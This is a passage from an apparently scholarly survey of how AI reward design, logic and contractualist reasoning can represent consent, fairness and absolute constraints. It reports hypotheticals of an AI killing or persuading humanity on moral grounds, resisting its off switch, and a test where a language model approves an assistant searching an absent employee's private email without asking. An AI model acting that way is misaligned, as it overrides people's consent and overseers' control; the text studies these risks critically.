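The problem in the care-robot experiment could be fixed in the same way as the one in the council's hearing, by adding a fourth proposition, "the person currently consents", to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues agree that this would work, but they object that designers must know which part of the past matters before they can record it. Designers will rarely know this in general social settings, and knowing what to record for a norm nobody has learned yet is almost the same as knowing the norm. Recording everything doesn't solve the problem either, they argue, because a state that contains the whole history never occurs twice, so the learner can't build up experience of it.

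That last argument works against a learner that keeps a separate entry for every state. It is much weaker against neural networks, which can treat two histories alike if they are similar in the ways that matter. The researchers partly conceded this in 2018, when they noted that a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary from one step to the next, could store the relevant history. The concession matters more now that reward models can take a whole transcript as input, including earlier refusals. The memory problem in the hallway example is therefore no longer a general objection to learned rewards.

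The remaining objection is that a network is hard to inspect. An engineer can look at the automaton for the care rule and see that withdrawing consent always moves it into the state that forbids care. To find out whether a network does the same, she has to test it with many refusals, worded differently and made at different times in the past. Neither the automaton nor the network can respond to a refusal that never entered the record because the patient made it to a night nurse.

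Research on fairness has taken the idea of memory further. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) compare two ways of delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 doses every month. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan, so the final totals don't show that B waits two months for its first delivery under the first plan.

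Alamdari and colleagues proved that a memory with finitely many states is enough for some judgements of this kind but not for others. It is enough when everyone's standing takes only finitely many values and an automaton can compute the current value from the sequence of events. Whether the latest signal was consent meets this condition, but a running total of doses does not, because it can grow without limit. In one of their simulations, a server handed out doughnuts to five customers over 100 steps. A recurrent network that learned an approximation of the history did better than some agents with a hand-designed memory, though not as well as the researchers' own algorithm.

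One way to keep the memory small is to discount past benefits. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, multiply each person's accumulated benefit by a factor below 1 at every step before adding the new benefit. With a factor of 0.9, the total can never exceed ten times the largest benefit available in one step, however long the process runs. They cite evidence that people also give less weight to distant events when judging fairness. Discounting works better for sharing out goods, such as doughnuts, than for recording refusals. A patient who refused a transfusion in January and hasn't changed her mind is still refusing in June, so a memory for consent should keep her latest answer at full weight until she gives a new one.

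### Strict priority and thresholds

Even a system that remembers every refusal must decide how much a refusal counts. Developers often need to combine several rewards, such as one for respecting refusals and one for benefiting patients. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that if any single Markov reward can rank all possible policies in the same order as a given method of combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards can too.

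Scoring policies by their expected points rules out strict priority, which ranks policies first by how well they respect refusals and uses benefit only to break ties. Suppose a violation subtracts 1,000 points and a unit of benefit adds 1. A policy that raises the chance of a violation by one in 10,000 loses 0.1 points on average, so it scores higher if it brings one extra unit of benefit, but strict priority ranks it lower. A heavier penalty doesn't solve this, because policies can choose their actions at random and so can differ in risk by arbitrarily small amounts. For any finite penalty, there is an increase in risk small enough for the benefit to outweigh it.

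A weighted sum can't represent a threshold either, for a related reason. Suppose a hospital wants its system to respect at least 99% of refusals. Below that rate, no amount of benefit makes up for a further lapse, but once the system reaches it, only benefit counts. A weighted sum trades refusals against benefit at the same rate everywhere, so it can't reproduce a ranking in which the trade-off changes at 99%. Skalse and Abate's exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when every available policy already meets the threshold, so that it makes no difference.

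These results concern the ranking of all policies. If a designer only needs one particular policy to rank first, and that policy uses no memory or randomness, some Markov reward will always rank it first. In a small, fully known environment, a large enough penalty will also make the best policy under strict priority the highest-scoring one. But Skalse and Abate point out that, in practice, training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. The penalty needed also depends on the environment, so one that is large enough in one hospital may be too small in another.

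Markov rewards also have trouble expressing rules that allow several policies equally. Abel and colleagues give an abstract case that fits consent well. Suppose a clinic must ask a patient's permission at least once, either when she books or when she arrives. Three policies are acceptable: ask at booking, ask on arrival, or ask both times. Suppose also that asking adds x points at booking and y on arrival, and that the state on arrival doesn't record whether anyone asked earlier. The three policies then score the same only if x and y are both zero, in which case never asking scores the same too. A reward can rank never asking last only if it also ranks some acceptable policies above others. A rule requiring the clinic to ask at least once avoids this side effect.

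### Whether the patient could have refused

Consent also requires that a refusal was possible. Skalse and Abate give "you should always be able to return to the start state" as an example of a task about possibility. An agent can satisfy it without ever going back. An ordinary Markov reward depends only on the state and action. They define a modal reward as one that also depends on the transition function, which gives the probability of every next state for each state and action.

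A modal reward depends on what is possible in an environment. For any modal reward and any one known environment, there is provably an ordinary reward that ranks all policies the same way. The designer works out what is possible in that environment and writes the results into the ordinary reward. But no ordinary reward matches a modal reward in every environment unless the modal reward is vacuous, meaning that its dependence on what is possible never affects the ranking of policies.

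To illustrate the result, imagined hospitals can each have a care robot and a red button for refusing care. Pressing the button stops the robot in the first hospital, but the button isn't connected in the second. A patient in each hospital says yes, doesn't press the button and receives care. The states and actions are the same, so an ordinary reward gives both robots the same score, whereas a modal reward can penalise the second one. A designer who has inspected the second hospital can write an ordinary reward that penalises care there, but that reward would also penalise care that patients freely accepted in the first. Skalse and Abate regard such a solution as contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people specify tasks for environments they don't yet know.

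One way a system can fail at consent is by treating a patient who has refused. The trajectory contains both the refusal and the treatment, so raters can mark it down and training can discourage the behavior, provided that some patients refuse during training. If every patient says yes, training gives the system no incentive to learn the difference between waiting for an answer and ignoring it. Developers can fix this by having testers refuse.

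In the other case, the patient could never have refused, though the trajectory in which she said yes may look perfect. Testers can sometimes uncover this failure too, by pressing the red button and finding that it does nothing. But pressing the button can't show them that a real patient kept quiet because she feared worse care from a doctor she depends on. The button would have worked if she had pressed it. Skalse and Abate's notion of possibility covers only what the transition function allows, and that function may not represent her fear.

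Rules in linear temporal logic have the same gap. Skalse and Abate note in passing that this language can describe only what actually happens, not what could have happened. In the care-robot formula, Kasenberg and colleagues define "until" to mean that the event after it must eventually occur, so every patient who consents must withdraw her consent at some point. The patient in their simulation always does, but in a real hospital the robot would break the rule if a patient was happy with her care and never withdrew. A weaker "until" that allows the event never to occur solves this, but then a robot also satisfies the rule if it cares for a patient who has no means of withdrawing.

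Branching-time logics can do better, because they describe the different ways events could continue from a given moment. In computation tree logic, which Skalse and Abate say can express many modal statements, a designer could require that at every step where the robot gives care, there is some possible continuation in which the patient withdraws consent. To check this rule, the system needs a model of what could happen next, not just a log of what happened.

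### Maximising within a rule

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) combines a branching-time rule with an ordinary reward. The reward describes the agent's mission, and the rule limits how the agent may pursue it. Makarova and Abbas imagine a home care robot that earns more reward the faster it reminds a person to take her medicine, helps her shower and makes her breakfast. The fastest order may conflict with the expectation that breakfast follows the shower and medicine follows breakfast, except on fasting days. They think it is easier to write such expectations as rules than to find reward values that lead the robot to meet them.

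The rules are written in probabilistic computation tree logic, which can express claims such as "with probability at least 0.85, the agent avoids the hazard until it reaches the goal". The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the rule. It then goes through the states one by one, discarding any action that would lower the probability of satisfying the rule below the required level and picking the most rewarding action from the rest. It stops when no single change would improve the policy. In the basic version, every policy it produces satisfies the rule, however much reward a violation would bring. Skalse and Abate showed that a weighted sum of rewards can't generally reproduce this combination of maximizing reward and always satisfying a rule.

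The guarantee covers only local optima, meaning policies that no single change of action can improve. The algorithm can miss a better policy that requires two changes at once. Makarova and Abbas tested the method on two environments, one with four states and one with six. It sometimes got stuck in the larger one, so they added a version that occasionally picks a permitted action at random. On the rule about the hazard, that version found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

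The method is not yet ready for a robot that has to respect consent in someone's home. It requires the transition probabilities in advance, and people have to supply the rule. It also treats everyone except the agent as part of the environment, so it models a patient's decisions as chance events. "The patient can refuse" then has to mean something like "the patient refuses with a probability above zero". By that definition, a patient who would never want to refuse is no different from one who can't. Expressing the freedom to refuse would require a model in which patients make their own choices.

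### The case for absolute constraints

Makarova and Abbas set their limits as probabilities. A stronger proposal is to prohibit some acts no matter how much good they would do. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, defends this on safety grounds and leaves aside whether the correct moral theory includes absolute prohibitions.

Barrington first argues that if an AI system's values favour killing millions of people, those values are far more likely to be faulty than to match what its designers would want on reflection. A ban will therefore almost always improve the system's behaviour. The argument also applies to consent, though the odds are less extreme. Suppose designers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they would want a system to sedate a competent patient against her will, and a 1 in 20 chance that faulty values would lead it to try. If it does try, the odds are 50 to 1 that its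 values are at fault. For minor matters, such as moving a user's files without asking, the designers might well have approved, so the case for an absolute ban is weaker.

The second argument applies when the system's values are accurate. A system that maximises welfare might decide to replace humanity with beings who turn resources into happiness more efficiently. Training it to believe falsely that humans are more valuable is risky, because that belief would affect its other conclusions and new evidence might overturn it. With a constraint, the system can believe that the replacement would be better and still not carry it out. Barrington adds the procedural argument that voters don't let elected officials maximise value without limits, and that the developers of a technology that will affect everyone should plausibly face similar restrictions.

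Barrington also argues that constraints make learning safer. Reinforcement learning systems discover what works by trying things, and some things they shouldn't try even once. A care robot banned from overriding refusals doesn't have to override one to learn that doing so is wrong. A system with a duty not to interfere with its off switch can prefer to keep running and still let people turn it off. Earlier proposals tried to make systems indifferent to whether anyone pressed the switch, which Barrington considers nearly impossible to get right.

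The main difficulty with absolute rules is handling risk. A system can never be certain that a patient who says "fine" means yes, so banning any chance of overriding a refusal would stop it from doing anything, while banning only acts that are certain to override one would permit almost everything. Barrington proposes calculating the expected severity of the violation, rounding it to the nearest multiple of a fixed unit, and comparing benefits only when the rounded figures are equal. Suppose overriding a refusal has a severity of 1 and the unit is 0.1. An act with a 3% chance of overriding a refusal has an expected severity of 0.03, which rounds to 0, so the system may do it if the benefits are large enough. An act with an 8% chance rounds to 0.1, and no benefit can make it preferable to an act that rounds to 0.

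Rounding the expected severity works better than ignoring small probabilities, because a tiny chance of killing a billion people still has a large expected severity. But small permitted risks add up: a system that accepts a 3% risk of overriding each of a million patients' refusals will override about 30,000 of them on average. Barrington notes a version of this problem and suggests making the rounding stricter as an agent takes more risks, but leaves open how much stricter. Barrington also leaves open the choice of rounding unit, which determines how absolute the rule is in practice.

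A system that rounds in this way also breaks the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you should choose an option whether or not some condition is true, you should choose it when you don't know if the condition is true. In Barrington's example, Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, pulling the trigger kills Amber, and not pulling it lets many other people die. Otherwise, pulling the trigger just frightens her. Ronnie shouldn't shoot if he knows the loaded chamber is in line, because he would be killing her, and he shouldn't shoot if he knows it isn't, because he would frighten her for nothing. But when he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero and he should shoot. Barrington accepts this result and explains that the duty disappears only when the risk is low, while the lives at stake still count. Critics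 may see it as a sign that the duty was never absolute.

Training such a system requires an unusual reward. Suppose a drug cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Ordinary training rewards a system for the cures and penalises it heavily for the deaths, so it learns to avoid the drug. Barrington would penalise the system for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovers. This penalty is a procedure signal, because it is given for taking an unacceptable risk, whatever the outcome. Alternatively, Barrington suggests training two modules, one that proposes actions and another that vetoes those with unacceptable risks.

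### The dangers of following rules

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), the philosopher William D'Alessandro argues that absolute constraints can be unsafe even though they forbid harm. He examines systems that follow deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong for reasons other than how good or bad their results are. He finds that several standard versions of these theories, including one based on consent, could recommend disaster.

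The argument from consent starts with the widely accepted principle that it is wrong to impose serious harm on someone without her consent. Every human life includes serious harms, and nobody can consent to being born, so some philosophers conclude that having children is wrong. Not having children wrongs nobody, since people who never exist have no rights. A powerful AI system that reached the same conclusion might expect people to use it to create vast numbers of new lives, for instance by settling other planets, and would regard each new life it helped create as a violation.

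The system's next step would depend on how it interpreted its duty. If it aimed to minimise the total violations it ever committed, it might disable or kill humanity now to avoid taking part in far more violations later. The nurse Ann faced the same kind of choice when taking one patient's blood would stop her from taking blood from five others. If the system accepted only permissible means, it could try to persuade people to stop having children. D'Alessandro considers this dangerous too, because a system with superhuman persuasion might need to convince only a small group of leaders.

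D'Alessandro argues that a theory built on agreement might not rule out causing human extinction, even though hardly anyone would agree to it. Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, the test is what people could reasonably reject. A system certain of its principles might consider people's objections unreasonable and disregard them.

D'Alessandro also describes an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that a strict duty not to cause harm would require people to do almost nothing. Even driving to the shops slightly changes when people meet and conceive children, and so affects who will exist and what they will suffer. A rule requiring consent from everyone an action affects would lead to a similar paralysis, since nobody can ask all of those people.

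D'Alessandro sees two problems with adding safety rules, such as "never kill people", on top of a moral theory. First, the rules may conflict with the theory. If a system's morality requires it to oppose procreation and its safety rules forbid that, it is unclear what the system should do. Second, the difficulty with risk returns, because a system that may not take any action above a certain level of danger still needs a way to choose when every option exceeds that level. It must still prefer causing a thousand deaths to causing human extinction. Barrington's rounding gives an answer in that case, because the two expected harms round to very different figures, but D'Alessandro says that no theory of this kind has yet won wide acceptance.

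D'Alessandro's examples all involve a system that applies a general moral theory to everything it does and has the power to act on its conclusions. The care-robot rule is much narrower. It covers only when one robot should give care to one person, and nobody could derive a duty to prevent births from it. D'Alessandro allows that deontological rules may work well in limited settings. But narrow rules leave gaps. A rule about giving care doesn't stop the robot from showing the patient's medical records to her daughter. Developers can add rules about records, visitors and any other cases they think of. They could instead use a single rule against doing anything that affects people without their agreement, but that would bring back the paralysis.

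## The view that systems should model what people would agree to

Contractualism is a family of moral theories in which the right act is the one that the affected people would accept after fair deliberation. It offers a middle option between narrow rules about consent and a general rule that would stop a system from acting. A system that can't consult everyone might still be able to work out what they would accept.

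In *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux (2025) distinguishes two strands of contractualism. In the Hobbesian strand, which David Gauthier developed, self-interested people accept moral limits because each gains from cooperating. In the Kantian strand, the parties also respect one another as equals. Rawls has them choose principles without knowing their own place in society, and Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Good reasons for rejecting a principle can include unfairness and loss of autonomy, as well as harm to a person's well-being.

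### Standards negotiated for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should meet standards that the relevant stakeholders have negotiated for each system's social role, rather than aim to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everybody's added together. A general-purpose assistant would have different standards from a self-driving car.

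Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example of what a preference score can miss. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The answers may accurately measure what users would enjoy, but they leave out the writers' claim to their own work. If 90 users each gain 1 point and 10 writers each lose 5, the total is still +40. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, which no total of this kind can represent. They justify this either by respect for the writers' claims or by the prediction that everyone would favour such a policy once they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

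Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers misdescribe what raters do. A rater who marks one answer as less harmful than another is usually judging it against a standard, not reporting a personal wish. The comparison is evidence about harmlessness, but it can be poor evidence. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a model trained on their majority view won't learn to avoid it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes give more weight to the people affected by the insult, partly because they know more about its effects.

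Their last argument is that people are unlikely to agree on a common scale for comparing one person's gains with another's, which adding up preferences requires. People can more easily agree on standards, such as cars stopping at red lights. Self-interested companies also have a reason to accept these standards, since all of them lose if their systems conflict, but few would build a system that served all of humanity impartially.

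Stakeholders may still fail to agree, and no set of standards will cover every case. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system can follow norms that people would agree to. If systems have little effect on outsiders, each party can run its own. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when systems do serious harm to other people.

### From full deliberation to cheaper approximations

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose a way for a system to estimate these hypothetical agreements. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time, information and computing power. Their ideal is a negotiation in which everyone affected by a decision takes part, with perfect information and unlimited time. They measure how good an arrangement x is by its Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash:

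Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Each Δu is one person's gain compared with having no agreement. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, sets out the psychological theory behind the proposal and uses an example to show how multiplying these gains differs from adding them. Two people must divide 10 tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. The sum is highest, at $20, if the second person takes everything, but the first would never agree to that. The product is highest, at 5 × 10 = 50, when each takes five tokens. Comparing products makes sense only among arrangements that leave nobody worse off, because two losses of 5 also multiply to +25.

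Full negotiation is rarely practical, because the people affected may be numerous or out of reach and the decision may be urgent. Levine, Franklin and colleagues suggest two ways to economise. A system can replace the meeting with a simulation or with the result of an earlier agreement. It can also settle many cases at once, by fixing how much weight each person's welfare gets or by adopting a general rule. Combining the two gives nine methods:

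| | One particular decision | Weights on people's welfare | A general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People negotiate | Everyone affected meets | A health agency decides how to share limited resources | A legislature debates a law |
| The system simulates | Virtual bargaining: predict what these people would agree to | Infer how much weight an act implies for each person | Universalization: imagine everyone acting this way |
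| The system reuses a result | Follow the closest precedent | Apply stored weights | Apply a stored rule |

They count training on human ratings as a use of precedent, because the model learns from judged cases and looks for the closest analogy. A system that can also simulate a bargain can detect when a precedent or rule no longer fits. Their example is a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. If all the neighbours have agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, enforcing the ban defeats its purpose.

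To choose among the methods, the system picks the one with the highest expected value of

Nash product − cost of the method

The effort each method takes includes computation, the complexity of storing a rule, and getting information from people. Suppose following a rule would produce a benefit of 40 and take effort equivalent to 1, while simulating a bargain would produce 50 and take 5. The simulation has the higher net benefit, 45 to 39. If the benefits were a tenth as large and the effort stayed the same, the rule would be better, 3 to 0.

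The formula has a technical problem because its product of gains and its cost are in different units. With two people, measuring in cents instead of dollars multiplies the product by 10,000 but the cost by only 100, so the choice of unit can change which method the formula selects. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to formalise the choice between methods. Their experiment used a simpler instruction to follow a rule if the case is standard or the stakes are low, and to simulate a bargain if the case is unusual and the stakes are moderate or high.

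### A short question at the deli

Five people are waiting at a deli counter when a customer comes in to ask whether the soup contains nuts. Under the stored rule "wait your turn", he must join the back of the line. A more refined rule might require only people who want to buy something to wait in line, so he could go straight to the counter.

A simulated bargain needs more information. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a study of queue-jumping with 403 participants that varied the main facts: how long the interruption would delay the line, how badly off the person would be without it, and whether it would defeat the purpose of the line. Suppose a customer wants to skip a line of five people to ask a 10-second question, which would save him a 10-minute wait. If the six of them bargain over this interruption alone, the five in line would each lose 10 seconds and gain nothing by letting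 him in, so they have no self-interested reason to agree unless he pays them.

If the customers bargain over a policy, they will probably agree to let people with quick questions go to the front. If everyone has such questions equally often, each person is held up five times for every question they ask. They lose 50 seconds and save 10 minutes, so everyone gains. The simulated bargain therefore allows the question that the stored rule forbids. Universalization reaches the same answer with less work, by checking whether people would end up worse off if every customer with a quick question went to the front.

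Now suppose the customer has five minutes of questions about a catering order for next week. By the same arithmetic, each person would lose 25 minutes for every 10 saved, and the bargainers would refuse. The refined rule still lets him through, because he isn't buying anything today.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, analysed 301 participants' judgements of 25 reasons for cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport, including those in the catering questions. Approval varied by degrees across the reasons, a pattern the refined rule could not explain. Participants also rated how each case would affect the people involved. Their verdicts correlated most strongly with their ratings of how much worse off people would be if everyone in that situation cut in. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign of agreement-based reasoning. But someone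 who cared only about a policy's overall results would also consider the effect of everyone cutting in, so the correlation doesn't settle which kind of reasoning people used.

### The test with language models

Experiments reviewed by Le Pargneux give better evidence that people simulate bargains. In one, a stranger offers a man a large sum to paint his absent neighbour's house blue. Many participants thought he could accept if the money was enough to compensate the neighbour, and they were more willing to allow it when the story described the neighbour as reasonable. When a later study varied the stakes in the same dilemma, about a third of participants switched between following the property rule and simulating a bargain, a third only simulated, and a third only followed the rule. A system that makes exceptions by simulating bargains would therefore use a method that many people don't use.

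Levine, Franklin and colleagues adapted the dilemma for AI agents. They wrote 120 "hard" stories, in which breaking a common rule does slight harm and benefits everyone involved, and 120 "easy" ones, in which it does serious harm for a small benefit to one person. They gave the stories to four language models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) with four prompts. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. The other three told the model to apply simple rules, to simulate a bargain, or to choose between the two.

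All the models were nearly perfect on the easy stories. On the hard ones, the rule prompt gave low accuracy, while the bargaining prompt was nearly perfect but used the most text. The prompt that let models choose came between them in both accuracy and length. It helped most with o4-mini, the smallest model.

In one hard story, an AI assistant needs an old work email to save a project. The email is in the private archive of an employee, Chloe, who is travelling and can't be reached. If the project succeeds, the team will get a $1.2 million bonus pool and Chloe's job will be secure for two years. With the rule prompt, DeepSeek R1 answered that the assistant should not open the archive, because the rule treats archived messages as private and makes no exception for urgency. With the bargaining prompt, it answered yes, on the grounds that Chloe would probably consent to a single targeted search.

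The researchers scored "yes" as correct. They chose the correct answers themselves by asking what would benefit everyone, and these were "yes" in every hard story and "no" in every easy one. In the bargaining prompt, they told the models to maximise mutual benefit and ignore any other ideas about morality. High accuracy therefore shows that the models can apply this standard when told to, but not that people in Chloe's position would agree with the result. The story also included the facts that would be hardest to find out, such as that the email wasn't sensitive and that Chloe wanted the project to succeed.

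The models were also told to consider the stakes when choosing a method. It is less clear whether they would do so unprompted. In *Resource rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) found that people put more effort into moral reasoning as the stakes rose, but the evidence for language models was mixed.

### Standing to object

Simulated bargaining does represent one part of procedure, each person's standing to object. Chloe can refuse a bargain, so the others must offer her terms that leave her better off. If she gains nothing, the Nash product is zero however much everyone else gains, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough bonus for the team can outweigh any loss to her. The simulation also has to include the reasons she might give, and a reviewer can check whether any are missing.

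But nobody asked Chloe, and the bargaining prompt told the models to assume that everyone was present, even if the story said otherwise. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin said of hypothetical social contract theories that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* applies his remark to virtual bargaining.

The method gives the assistant a reason not to ask when it already knows the answer. Suppose the assistant could phone Chloe but was already certain that she would agree. Calling her wouldn't change the decision, and the formula penalizes the call, so the assistant should skip it. It should ask only if the answer might lead to a better arrangement. Supporters could reply that Chloe may want to be asked, in which case opening the archive without asking reduces her gain. This does give the assistant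 a reason to call, but it treats being asked as one more benefit in the bargain, and a bigger bonus could compensate her for losing it.

The simulated parties are also better informed and more rational than real ones. Suppose a patient refuses surgery because he misunderstands it. His simulated counterpart, who has perfect information, would agree to it, so relying on the simulation removes a protection that real consent gives him. D'Alessandro's worry that a system might dismiss people's objections as unreasonable applies here too.

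### Unequal bargaining positions

The Nash product favours whichever party would do better without a deal. Suppose a firm and a worker can produce $100 together and must agree on how to divide it. If neither would earn anything without the other, the product is highest when they take $50 each. If the firm could earn $40 without the worker, the product is highest when the firm takes $70 and the worker takes $30 for the same work, because each then gains $30 from the deal.

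Many people think something is wrong when a worker accepts terrible pay and conditions because every alternative is worse. Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that the most straightforward version of their theory implies that nothing is. They suggest that the belief in equal rights may come from rules that people stored after earlier bargains. That might explain why people hold the belief, but not whether a system should act on it.

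Learning from human judgements may not correct the bias. Le Pargneux and Cushman (2024) found that people's moral judgements favour the party with more bargaining power and hold the weaker party to stricter standards. In one scenario from the research, described in The Psychologist, Brian has more potential business partners than George, and participants thought it appropriate for Brian to put less effort into their deal for the same benefit. However, *Hard bargains and even splits*, which compared several cultures, found that people think it fair to favour the advantaged party when that party has more bargaining power, but the disadvantaged one when there is no bargaining. A system trained on such judgements could learn either tendency, depending on how developers framed the cases.

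Contractualists have two main replies. One is to start the bargain from a fair position instead of the actual one. If the simulation leaves out the firm's $40 alternative, the worker gets $50 again. The other, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, is to require not only mutual benefit but also that developers be able to justify a system's standards to each stakeholder on grounds that none could reasonably reject. Either reply would help the worker, but someone has to decide which advantages the simulation should leave out or which objections are reasonable. The bargain can't settle those questions because they must be answered before it begins.

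Animals and future generations cannot bargain. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the psychological theory cannot easily explain people's moral judgements about them. A system could simulate representatives for them, but its designers would first have to decide that animals and future generations deserve a place in the negotiation.

### Wrong models of the parties

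A simulated bargain also depends on how well the system knows the people in it. Levine, Franklin and colleagues allow simpler simulations to fill in missing information with reasonable assumptions about what people want. Doctors do the same when they presume an unconscious patient's consent. Most patients would accept a blood transfusion, but a Jehovah's Witness might not. If a system is right about 95% of 1,000 patients, it is wrong about 50, and these will mostly be people with unusual values, who most need to be able to refuse.

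The errors may also favour whoever runs the simulation. The assistant that predicts Chloe's answer works for her director, who wants the email. If it underestimates how much she values her privacy, he benefits and she may never find out.

Supporters can point to several safeguards. In the formula, information is worth more when the system is uncertain about what people want, so a system that isn't sure about Chloe has more reason to ask her, provided it recognises that it is unsure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant should not assume it knows people's preferences for certain, or carry them over from one context to another without good reason. Levine, Franklin and colleagues suggest a debate in which a separate AI system represents each stakeholder and a human committee accepts or rejects the result. The committee could catch some mistakes, but its members might know no more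 about Chloe than the assistant does.

The remaining safeguard is to consult the people themselves. Levine and colleagues consider actual negotiation particularly important for new situations that involve many parties. They leave open when negotiation is worth the resources it takes, and their experiment offered the models only rules and simulated bargains.

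## The view that consent and voice must be obtained, not predicted

On this view, consent is something a person does, and even an accurate prediction of it is no substitute. If Chloe agrees to let an assistant search her email archive, her agreement makes the search permissible. Until she agrees, the search is an intrusion, even if everyone who knows her is sure what she would say. The view treats voice the same way. A council has not heard its residents if it only predicts, even correctly, what they would say at a hearing.

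### Consent as an act

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes giving consent as using a normative power, an ability to change what other people may or must do. By saying yes, a car owner can turn what would have been theft into borrowing. If she never says yes, she hasn't used the power, so nothing changes. Enoch presents this as one of two standard objections to hypothetical consent, namely that it can't replace actual consent. He compares relying on hypothetical consent to offering a thirsty person water that would have been there if circumstances had been different.

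The other standard objection is that hypothetical consent doesn't explain why an act is permissible. Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. Enoch sets out the objection as an argument in five steps, which for this patient go as follows:

1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have consented to it.
2. She would have consented because she wants to live and cares about the people and projects in her life.
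3. If A holds because of B, and B holds because of C, then A holds because of C.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because she wants to live and cares about those people and projects.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

A simulated agreement with Chloe faces the same problem. If the search is acceptable because it saves the project and protects her job, those benefits justify it directly, and the simulated "yes" adds no further justification.

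The two objections also combine into a dilemma. Consent might matter because it expresses a person's will, or because it shows that she has good reason to accept something. A forecast doesn't express her will, and if only her reasons matter, a doctor can consider them directly. Hypothetical consent could still be useful as evidence. For example, someone who wakes a stranger on a train at the last stop relies on a very safe guess about what the stranger would want. But Enoch thinks that in cases such as the transfusion, people expect hypothetical consent to be more than evidence.

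### A limited role for hypothetical consent

Enoch grants the argument up to step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If a biological process depends only on whether the substance dissolves, then solubility explains the process better than any one structure does. Likewise, the unconscious patient might have agreed out of fear of death, a sense of duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in all of these cases without needing to know which one is real, then the fact that she would have agreed does explain why treatment is permissible.

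This reply is weaker when the question is what someone would accept if they were rational, because answering that question already involves judging which reasons are good. It may therefore be of little help to systems that simulate rational, fully informed bargainers.

To answer the objection that hypothetical consent is no substitute for actual consent, Enoch asks why actual consent matters. He finds two concerns, both connected with autonomy. Nonalienation is the concern that a person's life should follow the commitments she identifies with. Sovereignty is the concern that she should have the last word on certain matters. In his example of sovereignty, his daughter won't pass him the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. He has no deep commitment to salt, but if he insists and she still refuses, she is overriding a decision that belongs to him.

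He tests the distinction on patients who need a transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist who refuses blood because of a faith that is central to who she is. Another is afraid of needles and would like to overcome the fear.

| | Awake and refusing | Unconscious, but would have refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses because of faith | Treatment offends against sovereignty and nonalienation | Treatment still offends against nonalienation |
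| Refuses because of a fear of needles | Treatment offends against sovereignty | Enoch thinks the doctor may treat |

Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for nonalienation but can never satisfy the concern for sovereignty. Sex is his clearest example of the concern for sovereignty. If a woman says no, nothing she would have said under other conditions makes sex with her permissible.

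The verdicts in the table rest on intuition, and Enoch is unsure whether a doctor may ever transfuse the Christian Scientist. Separating deep commitments from superficial ones also requires judging what is central to someone else's identity. Enoch notes that we may not want the state to make such judgments about its citizens. The same concern applies to an employer whose software reads everyone's email.

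Enoch also mentions a case, which he credits to the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, that shows how a perfect prediction can mislead. A colleague who is away from his office would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you took the book without asking. A system that predicts his answer to the request would predict "yes" and take the book. To avoid this mistake, it would have to predict how he would feel about not being asked, and it could satisfy him only by asking.

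### An AI that waits for permission

The *Consent* page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, lists attempts to apply these ideas to AI. In one from 2019, Abram Demski proposes a system that would act only when it was confident that a person wanted something done and understood the consequences, rather than one that learns people's values and then optimises for them.

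Demski gives the example of a golem, an artificial creature, that hates every moment of its existence and would prefer to die but sincerely believes that it loves life. A system that maximised the golem's real preferences would have a reason to kill it. A system that respected its autonomy could discuss with the golem what it wants, but would not kill it or try to change its mind.

A household robot built this way would stand idle until its owner had read the instruction booklet. If she then said she agreed to discuss her commands, the robot could ask what she meant and warn her about consequences. It would not ask about her private life, even if the answers would teach it a lot about her values, because agreeing to discuss her commands doesn't cover such questions.

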